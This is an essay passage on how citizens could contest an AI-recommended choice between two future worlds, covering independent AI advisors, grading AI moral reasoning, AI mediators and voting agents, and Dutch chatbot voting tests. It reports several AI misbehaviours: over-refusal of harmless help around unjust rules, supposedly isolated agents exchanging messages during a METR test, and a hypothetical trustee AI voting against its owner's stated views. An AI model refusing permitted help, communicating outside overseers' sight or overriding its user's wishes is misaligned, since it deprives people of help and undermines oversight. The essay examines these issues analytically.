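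There is much less evidence about shared mistakes in ethics. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes an experiment in which people asked models for harmless help in getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd. All the models were at least somewhat too deferential to such rules. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling the difference. Despite the shared failing, a citizen with advisors from several companies would have been more likely to get a useful answer than one who relied on OpenAI alone.

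### What independence would require

The fifth of the tests for real contestation asks that the citizen not depend on the system that produced the conclusion. For several advisors to give her that independence, they would need at least the following:

- Different developers, so that one company's training methods or private instructions can't affect every advisor.
- Different training data. This may be the hardest to arrange, because large models learn from much of the same public text. Spiro suggests this overlap as one possible cause of the correlated forecasts.
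- Separate funding. Neither a government that favours World B nor the company that recommended it should be able to reward an advisor's developer for finding no flaws.
- Access to the original reasoning. If five very different advisors see only the same summary, none of them can notice what the summary omits.
- No contact between the systems. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during a test.

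Giving advisors the original reasoning could make them less independent, because they might all adopt the inquiry's framing of the question. Organisers could have some advisors compare the two worlds before reading any of the inquiry, and have others read the inquiry first and criticise it. These approaches match the two ways Goldman says a second opinion can be worth having.

Even if organisers met all these conditions, they should measure how much the systems' errors overlap. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the original judge, although the researchers had expected it to. The setup with the least overlap brought the largest gain in accuracy, 10 points, and the one with the most overlap brought the smallest, 3 points. Pairing a model that tended not to reach a verdict with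 a more decisive one reduced the overlap. The comparison covers only six setups, but it suggests that model family is a poor guide to whether two systems will make different errors.

Organisers can directly measure how much the advisors' misses overlap by planting mistakes in practice reports. Suppose they plant 200 and each of five advisors misses 40. If the misses were unrelated, there would be only about a 6 percent chance that any of the 200 escaped all five. If 20 escaped all five, the organisers would know that the advisors shared a weakness and could see what the 20 had in common.

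They should also include some people who work without AI. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett on creative tasks, which found that models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did. A philosopher who read a sample of the inquiry unaided would be slow, but her mistakes would probably overlap less with the advisors'. This protection is limited because AI systems learn from human writing. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were already biased on much the same subjects as the models, though the finding rests on only five categories of question and narrowly missed statistical significance.

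### Letting each generation grade the next

Independent advisors are of little use if they are all bad at philosophy, so people also need evidence that an AI system is competent. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein, again writing as Bentham's Bulldog, estimates about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. In one route, which he calls the "escalating ladder", human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether the philosophers like their conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train systems somewhat better than the graders, those systems would grade the next generation, and so on.

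The ladder depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Adelstein gives the example of Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of recent decades, whose work is easier to recognise as very good than to match. This is true, but readers today also know what other philosophers have said about Parfit over many years. They would have no such help with an AI system whose best ideas were new. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubts that recursive self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. He and Adelstein also discussed whether people could tell that an AI system was superhuman at philosophy.

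Kim and colleagues' results show how the climb could fail. When they used one model's answers to mark other models, the grading model tended to underrate models more accurate than itself, because it marked a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. It also overrated weaker models that shared its mistakes. A model grading philosophy would read arguments instead of comparing answers, so it might learn from a better system. But it might also reject a correct argument against one of its own errors.

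Small losses would also compound. If each generation passed on 95 percent of what makes moral judgement good, about 60 percent would remain after ten generations. People could check the grading on the lowest rung but would have to trust the grading on the higher ones, so the ladder would not remove most of the regress.

Adelstein admits that greater philosophical skill might not lead to the truth. The ideal Kantian, who puts duties and respect for persons first, might be as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, so the most skilled system could argue superbly for either a Kantian or a utilitarian world. He finds it more plausible that enough skill reveals which moral theories are true, just as some competence in biology lets people see that evolution is true. But the analogy may not hold, because biologists could check evolution against fossils and living species.

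### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MOREBENCH* (2025) shows what the lowest rung of a ladder might look like. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to 3 (critically important). The largest group, about 39 percent, concerns whether a model identifies the relevant considerations. Others concern whether its reasoning is clear and logical and whether its suggestions are helpful and harmless.

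The criteria seem to be fairly neutral between verdicts. For 30 cases, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions, and the average scores of 0.53 and 0.55 were not significantly different. The AI models did well at avoiding harmful suggestions, but on average they met fewer than half of the criteria for logical reasoning, such as explaining how competing considerations should be weighed.

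Lazar thinks these scores make the models look worse than they are, because *MOREBENCH* doesn't show how well people would do on the same task. He and Menghang Zhu gave models the instructions that the human experts had followed when writing the criteria. The models then scored as high as 89 percent by *MOREBENCH*'s method. Lazar concludes that good reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

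Lazar is less satisfied with the coherence of the models' judgements. In one test, his team wrote seven versions of a statement, each clearly better than the last, and had models choose between each version and an unrelated statement. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as it improves. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent for coherence. They seemed less coherent on subjects further from those in their later training, and the team plans to investigate why. If the pattern is real, it is worrying for World B, because the choice between 10 billion people and 10 trillion digital minds is very different from the dilemmas developers usually train models on.

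Fair criteria for grading reasoning give equally good arguments for World A and World B the same score. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know which world to choose, but it matters much less for an advisor, whose main job is to raise considerations a citizen would otherwise miss. That is also the kind of expertise a citizen can most reasonably rely on.

The regress also returns in grading. *MOREBENCH* uses an AI model to decide whether each criterion has been met. When compared with human experts, the model had an F1 score of about 76 out of 100, a measure that combines how many of the correct labels it found with how many of its labels were correct. That may be good enough to rank models, but a well-worded argument could still get credit it doesn't deserve.

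An advisor's stated reasons may also have nothing to do with its verdict. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Three quarters compared the models' verdicts with some supposed right answer, and none investigated whether a model's justification was the real basis for its verdict. *MOREBENCH* partly addresses this by grading models' intermediate reasoning, though for some commercial models the researchers could see only a summary of that reasoning.

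A citizen can roughly test whether her advisor's recommendation depends on the reason it gives. If the advisor supports World B because of its higher total welfare, she can ask it to suppose that each digital mind has a welfare of only 0.05. World B's total would then be 500 billion, less than World A's 800 billion. If the advisor still recommends World B but gives a new reason, its recommendation did not depend on the first one.

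### Choosing methods by their success on checkable questions

Adelstein thinks the most promising plan may be one he attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories. People would find out which system did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where they can check the answers, and then ask it the questions they can't check. They would be choosing a moral adviser by its past record, a kind of evidence Goldman describes, without having to grade its philosophy.

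The plan assumes that good methods carry over from one subject to another, and Adelstein concedes that they might not. *MOREBENCH* provides some evidence against this assumption. Models' scores for moral reasoning were almost unrelated to their scores on mathematics, coding and general reasoning benchmarks, with correlations between about −0.25 and 0.22. The evidence is weak because it covers few models, the models are similar, and Lazar disputes what the moral scores mean. It also does not compare different constitutions, as Shulman's plan would.

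The critical level makes no difference to any forecast. Two systems could agree about every eclipse, proof and drug trial while one set the level at 0 and the other at 5, so success on checkable questions would give people no reason to prefer either. A defender could answer that success would support general habits of reasoning, such as a preference for simple theories, and that these habits would settle the moral question. A preference for simplicity probably would favour totalism, which has no critical level to specify. But simple theories do well in physics because the world fits them. The citizen wants to dispute, among other things, whether value is simple in the same way.

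The plan also deals poorly with the possibility that ethics depends on starting points. Adelstein notes that reasoning may not lead to the right moral view without the right intuitions. He hopes that training for superintelligence will remove biases such as neglecting the scale of a problem. A totalist might see the citizen's attachment to 10 billion living people as that kind of bias, while the citizen herself might see it as the reason World B is wrong. A forecasting record can't show which of them is mistaken.

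### Agreement between differently built systems

Adelstein suggests combining these methods and trusting the results where they converge. If a system from the top of a ladder and the winner of Shulman's contest agreed about World B, that would be stronger evidence than agreement between two versions of one model. But Goldman's question still applies: how likely would they be to agree if the conclusion were false? Systems that had learned ethics from similar material might well agree even then.

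AI models already show signs of a common leaning. When *MOREBENCH* had models reason within a named moral theory, they averaged about 65 percent for utilitarianism and 66 percent for Kantian ethics, but 58 percent for virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and 57 percent for contractarianism, which starts from agreements between self-interested people. These scores measure skill rather than belief, and the gaps are modest. Even so, five advisors could produce many good utilitarian arguments about World B and few good ones about what kind of people would agree to their own replacement.

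Developers could make agreement between systems more informative by deliberately training them on different material. They might train one on material with very little utilitarian philosophy and another on the work of moral traditions that current datasets underrepresent. If both still arrived at totalism, it would be harder to dismiss their agreement as a product of their training data. This would probably be expensive, and a system with little exposure to a theory might reject the theory simply because it understood it poorly.

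Disagreement among AI systems is often more useful than agreement to a citizen who wants to contest a conclusion. If five systems endorse World B, she has to work out how independent they are before she knows how much weight to give their agreement. If one system instead objects that the report never justifies replacing the people alive today, she can check the report herself without first deciding which system to trust.

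## Turning individual objections into a public decision

The government can go ahead with World B even after the citizen has confirmed that the report never justifies replacing the people alive today, and even if a million others find the same gap with their own advisors. Their objections can constrain the government only if they reach a body that has to answer them and can reopen the conclusion.

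Public objections have changed a formula like this before. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) describe how the United States allocated kidney transplants in the early 2000s, mainly by time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was fair to the elderly and whether it accounted for urgency. After 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The weights, like the critical level, were value judgements inside a calculation, and patients helped to change them.

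### From a million letters to a decision

If a million citizens each sent the government a 100-word objection, the objections would total 100 million words, as long as the inquiry itself. Officials would need AI to read them for the same reason the citizen needed an advisor. AI systems would probably collect the objections, group them, draft replies and prepare the material for whoever decides. People would have to check the systems' work at each step.

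It is fairly easy to check whether every letter was collected. The government can publish the letters without names, in a register where each sender can find her own. But the number of letters making a point is a poor measure of how many people believe it, because advisors built on the same model may write nearly the same letter for very different users.

Grouping is riskier because a letter can contain more than one objection. The citizen's letter objects to the zero critical level and also to the replacement of living people. An AI system might file it under "critical level" and lose the objection she cares about most. To check for such errors, organisers could draw 300 letters at random and have people sort them by hand. If they found no mistakes, they could be about 95 percent confident that the system had misfiled fewer than 1 percent of all the letters. But that could still be nearly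 10,000 letters, and the decisive objection might appear in only one of them. Senders should therefore be able to see where the system put their letters and correct any mistakes. A system from another developer should also search the register for reasons that fit none of the groups.

A government could most easily evade an objection when replying to it, perhaps without meaning to. Asked why replacing humanity is acceptable, an AI system could write eloquently about honouring the human heritage without answering the question. A named official should sign each reply, and the people who raised the objection should say whether it addresses their point. If they say it doesn't, someone else has to decide who is right. Researchers have proposed or tested several arrangements that could do this, which differ greatly in how much of the decision they leave to people.

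### An AI mediator

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published an experiment with the Habermas Machine, an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and designed to find common ground in a group. Members of a small group first wrote their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted candidate statements for the whole group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked them, criticised the winner, and then ranked revised versions. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

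More than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups also ended less divided than they began. The system at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but Tessler and colleagues report that it tended to give minorities too much weight after processing the critiques.

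The researchers repeated the exercise with a representative sample of the British public. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes this "virtual citizens' assembly" as three weekly one-hour sessions, without the fact-finding and expert testimony of a real assembly. People can discuss the voting age without much preparation, but a group discussing World B without expert help might never hear about critical levels.

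A mediator also needs a rule for combining preferences, and choosing one is a value judgement too. Suppose five people rate two statements out of 10. The first gets 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and the second gets 6 from everyone. Adding up the ratings favours the first statement by 37 to 30, while counting only the lowest rating favours the second by 6 to 1. Tessler and colleagues note that both kinds of rule were tried in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. The later system combines rankings instead, partly because people who give ratings can gain an advantage by exaggerating how strongly they feel. A citizen who objects to adding up welfare might reasonably want to know how the mediator combines her opinion with other people's.

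Critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recounts Volpe's argument that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which deliberation need not aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of what to optimise already contains a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that technical fixes of this kind can take the politics out of political questions.

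The criticism applies to the choice between the two worlds. Supporters and opponents of World B could probably all endorse "decisions about the future should respect the welfare of every being, human or digital". This statement leaves out the critical level and replacement, but a government could present it as public agreement. Mediation seems more useful earlier in the process, for example to help people describe a third world they would like the inquiry to consider.

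### AI agents that vote for citizens

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on legislation for them. The agent would learn the citizen's opinions, ethical intuitions and spending priorities, read every bill and vote accordingly. The citizen could overrule it or decide how much freedom to give it. Lavi thinks this would make direct democracy possible in large societies, where nobody has time to study every law.

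She sets aside errors and bias in the technology, on the assumption that developers must solve these before anyone adopts the model, and considers what would still worry her:

- Populism. People can be manipulated, and so can their agents through the sources they read. She would protect basic principles as constitutions do, with separate procedures for decisions of different orders.
- Privacy. A digital vote is harder to keep secret. She answers that armies and banks manage similar risks, and that people now care less about political privacy.
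- Power. Leaders would have to build the system and then give up their own power to it. She calls this the most pressing worry, and her only reply is that a model nobody develops has no chance at all.

The reply about privacy is weak, because a secret ballot also protects people from employers or relatives who want to control their votes, and an agent would store each vote and the reasons for it. Her answer to populism is better, and it suggests that the agents should have no part in a decision as basic as World B.

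An experiment with real users gives another reason to do so. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public website where AI agents interviewed their users and then deliberated on their behalf. When agents wrote opinions from memory instead of interviewing their users on the topic, the opinions resembled each other more closely (an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 is the maximum). In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions in one deliberation opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer profiles of their users didn't write more distinctive opinions.

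Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similar wording doesn't prove that an agent misrepresented anyone. But the similarity suggests that the underlying model supplies an opinion when the user hasn't, which it would nearly always have to do on World B. If 10 million citizens used agents built on one model and 90 percent had never said anything about population ethics, a slight leaning in the model towards totalism could produce 9 million votes for World B. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic, citing evidence that models can predict majority groups better than minorities but become more accurate and less biased when given more personal information. That information would help only if it included something relevant to the question.

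Users of the *Habermolt* site could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system ever revised one. Low and colleagues treat this as a failure of the design, though some users may simply have been satisfied. They also point out that a revision doesn't show whether the user is correcting her agent or has changed her mind, and that correcting one opinion doesn't change similar ones the agent has already submitted elsewhere.

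Someone would also have to tell the agents whose judgement to follow. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares AI voters that act as delegates, following a person's stated views, with trustees that serve her long-term interests, and gives an example in which the two vote differently. A trustee could vote for World B against its owner's stated views, on the grounds that she would agree after enough reflection.

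### Citizens chosen by lot

A government could instead ask a random sample of citizens to judge a debate between AI systems about each serious objection. This borrows from citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group studies a contentious issue and makes recommendations. Low and colleagues note that people often regard these recommendations as more legitimate than a legislature's, but that assemblies are slow, expensive and open to only a few people at a time.

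The sample would decide only whether the government had adequately answered one objection, which is a much smaller task than deciding whether World B is better. AI systems would argue the case, and people would judge it. No published experiment appears to have tested the whole arrangement.

Here is how a reopening rule might work. The legislature decides that the government must reopen a conclusion if more than 10 percent of the public would uphold an objection to it after hearing both sides. A random sample of 1,000 people hears the objection about replacement, reads the government's reply and watches a debate about whether the reply is good enough. Of these, 150, or 15 percent, uphold the objection. The margin of error is

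1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

so the 95 percent interval runs from about 12.8 to 17.2 percent. All of it is above 10 percent, and the government has to reopen the conclusion. With a sample of only 100, the same 15 percent would have an interval of about 8 to 22 percent, and the government could argue that the true figure might be below the threshold.

Reopening a conclusion should mean that the government suspends any action based on it, the inquiry addresses the objection, and a new sample judges the result. If 15 percent of the public will always reject totalism, the same objection shouldn't stop the process forever, so each objection might reopen a conclusion only once unless somebody finds a new reason. Final approval of World B would be a separate decision that could require a large majority in a referendum.

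### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold for review makes sense when a decision is irreversible, because an unnecessary review only causes a delay. If wrongly replacing humanity would be 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay, a one-year review is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing that mistake. A low threshold also helps because a good objection to an unfamiliar argument may persuade few people at first. For a decision the government could undo, such as spending more on the welfare of wild animals, a higher threshold of 30 or 40 percent might be enough.

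Irreversibility also affects who should get the benefit of the doubt. If the whole interval must be above 10 percent to trigger a review, at least 121 of the 1,000 people have to uphold the objection. A more cautious legislature could let the government proceed only if the whole interval is below 10 percent, meaning that no more than 82 people uphold it. This seems the better rule for World B, though it would bring more unnecessary reviews. An objection that 8 percent of the public would uphold would trigger one nearly 40 percent of the time.

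Any threshold this low has a serious problem. In the experiments on factual debates, between 30 and 42 percent of people finished with the wrong answer. If a similar share upheld a bad objection, every objection would pass a 10 percent threshold, and the government could not use the vote to distinguish good objections from bad ones.

Upholding an objection therefore has to require more than a yes vote. A panellist might have to state the objection in her own words, apply it to a changed case, explain what the reply fails to answer and report high confidence. In the debate experiments, giving more weight to confident votes helped slightly. Organisers could include some objections they know to be mistaken, to measure how often panellists uphold them. One might claim that World A would win if the digital minds had a welfare of 1 instead of 2, when World B would still win by 10 trillion to 800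 billion. A threshold of 10 percent would be usable if 4 percent of panellists upheld such mistakes, but if 20 percent did, the legislature would need a stricter test or a higher threshold.

The margin of error also assumes a random sample, but people can decline to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), respondents who saw little benefit in AI were less willing to join a deliberation that used it than one run by humans, while those who thought well of AI were about equally willing to join either. Suppose half the public is sceptical of AI, and 20 percent of sceptics would uphold the objection, compared with 8 percent of everyone else. Then 14 percent of the public would uphold it. If sceptics are half as likely to accept the invitation, the sample will show about 12 percent, or 120 people, which is one fewer than the less cautious rule requires. Organisers could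 offer a version with human advocates and written material, and compare the panel's attitudes to AI with the public's.

The legislature should set the threshold before the inquiry reports its findings, when nobody knows which side it will help, and should need a large majority to change it afterwards. A citizens' assembly could propose the figure. A government that wants World B shouldn't set the threshold, and neither should the company whose system recommended World B. It shouldn't be left to AI as a technical matter either, because it reflects how much delay people will accept for protection against a mistake. The people who choose which objections go to a panel have almost as much power as those who set the threshold, so a small group drawn by lot might do that job.

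### Whether the public would accept advice from AI

Both panels and private advisors depend on people's willingness to listen to AI on moral questions. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read about either human or AI advisors advising on dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Across the studies, people trusted AI advisors less than human ones, and trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian. They also expected AI to make utilitarian decisions. Even people who agreed with an AI advisor's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human one.

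The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people also distrusted advice that put the welfare of a larger number of strangers above that of people closer to home. The recommendation of World B does this on an enormous scale, so many people would probably reject it immediately. That might protect them if the recommendation is wrong, but nobody would learn why it is wrong. They might also distrust an honest advisor that explained the case for totalism.

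Distrust of AI advisors may protect people less than it seems to. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, advice influenced people even when they thought poorly of the AI advisor. Myers and Everett mainly measured how people perceived the advisors. A citizen could tell a pollster that she would never take moral advice from a machine and still be influenced by it.

### Unequal advisors and divided citizens

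Some people would use advisors far more than others. In a Dutch survey reported in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 8.4 percent aged 35 to 54 and 5.9 percent aged 55 or older. If most objections to World B came through advisors, few might come from older people.

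The quality of AI advisors could be as unequal as their use. A wealthy citizen might pay for an advisor that spends hours on the inquiry, while her cleaner uses a free one that reads only the summary. *Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay about designing a hypothetical democracy from scratch, warns that AI advisors could give people from marginalised groups worse suggestions without those people noticing. It also notes that wealthy incumbents often capture existing channels for voluntary public input.

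The reopening rule would reduce this inequality somewhat, because a good objection from anyone's advisor goes before the whole panel, and 10,000 copies of it count no more than one. But if the poorest citizens have the worst advisors, objections that arise from their lives are the most likely to be missing. A government could fund a public advisor with a fixed computing budget for every citizen and regularly test it in different languages and with people with different levels of education. The government should also accept objections that people write or dictate without AI.

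Equal access wouldn't prevent division if every advisor argued for its user's position. The citizen and her neighbour who likes World B would each receive a constant supply of excellent arguments, and each would learn about the other's view mainly from an advisor arguing against it. *Democracy on Mars 3* makes a related criticism of AI representatives. A system that deals only with separate individuals and then adds up their preferences leaves out democracy's role in bringing people together and helping them respect one another.

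There is little evidence about how serious this would be. Groups in the Habermas Machine experiment became less divided, but that system was designed to find agreement, and nobody has studied a society of rival advocates over several years. A simple precaution would be to require every objection an advisor drafts to include the strongest reply the advisor can find. The citizen would then have to mention in her letter that a positive critical level can make a mildly good life count as a loss, and her neighbour would see that she had considered it.

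### What happened when people asked chatbots how to vote

Voting advice is the closest thing to a real trial of personal advisors in public decisions. A week before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *AP warns* (2025), which reported a test of four well-known chatbots. The authority created profiles of voters whose answers matched the positions of particular parties, then asked each chatbot for its top three recommendations.

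The chatbots put either the PVV, on the right, or GroenLinks-PvdA, on the left, first in more than 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so more than 80 percent of the time. They almost never put some other parties first, even when a profile matched one of those parties exactly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) calls this a "vacuum-cleaner effect", in which the chatbots steered progressive voters to one party and conservative voters to the other, and almost never recommended the political centre. It adds that voters, researchers and journalists can check how the established Dutch voting aids work, but can't find out why a chatbot gave a particular answer. Before the later municipal elections, the authority found that chatbots also overlooked local parties, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal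 elections*.

The authority tested only four chatbots with invented voters, so the results don't show that anyone voted differently. Its method is still useful because it doesn't require agreement about which party is best. Organisers could test moral advisors the same way by inventing 1,000 citizens, half of whom count every life above zero in full and half of whom accept a critical level of 5, and giving them no other views about the two worlds. An advisor should tell the first half that World B fits their values and the second half that World A does. If it recommended World B to 90 percent of each half, it would be ignoring what its users believed.

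Brazil's electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, approved *Resolução nº 23.755* in March 2026. The resolution bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking or recommending candidates or parties, even when a user asks. Their systems also may not recommend a vote or express an electoral preference. Writing in Mint before Israel's election of 27 October 2026, the interim head of Israel's elections committee urges AI companies to adopt the same principle everywhere. The official argues that a voting recommendation involves judgements about values and trade-offs, and that an apparently impartial machine can hide the assumptions behind those judgements. The official would still let chatbots explain policies and compare parties' positions, and wants companies to publish the limits they set so that these don't become an excuse to suppress criticism.

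A similar rule for World B would let an advisor calculate the effect of the critical level and raise objections, but not tell its user which world to choose, leaving the value judgement to her. The advisor could still steer her by choosing which objections to raise. A strict regulator might also treat "the report never justifies replacing the people alive today" as a recommendation to vote no, so the rule should explicitly allow advisors to criticise the report.

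### If the AI system decides better than the public

Someone who cares mainly about good decisions may find all of this misguided. If the inquiry behind World B is much better at ethics than the public, every successful objection is more likely to introduce a mistake than remove one. Adelstein's case for a handoff rests partly on this thought, as does the old complaint that voters don't know enough to govern.

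The argument is strong where people can measure the quality of decisions. If one method of allocating vaccines reliably saves more lives, a public vote for another method would be hard to defend. But no such measure exists for World B, so the inquiry's defenders would be asking the public to take its superiority on trust.

Public input can also improve decisions. *Democracy on Mars 3* points out that even people who know little about policy know a lot about their own lives and needs, and that leaders have less reason to heed people who can't vote. The kidney consultations revealed faults that patients had experienced themselves. Nobody has experienced World B, but the people it would replace know best what they would lose.

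The reopening rule also sacrifices less decision quality than a simple referendum would, because the public doesn't substitute its own answer for the inquiry's. A system with a good reply to the objection about replacement could still give it, and someone who cares only about good decisions should want to know whether that reply exists.

Delay can still do harm, as it presumably did to patients who were waiting for a transplant during the 20 years of the kidney reforms. A legislature could limit each review to a year and allow temporary, reversible action in an emergency. If a government claimed that an emergency required it to replace humanity before the review was over, the panel should hear the evidence for that claim before the government acts.
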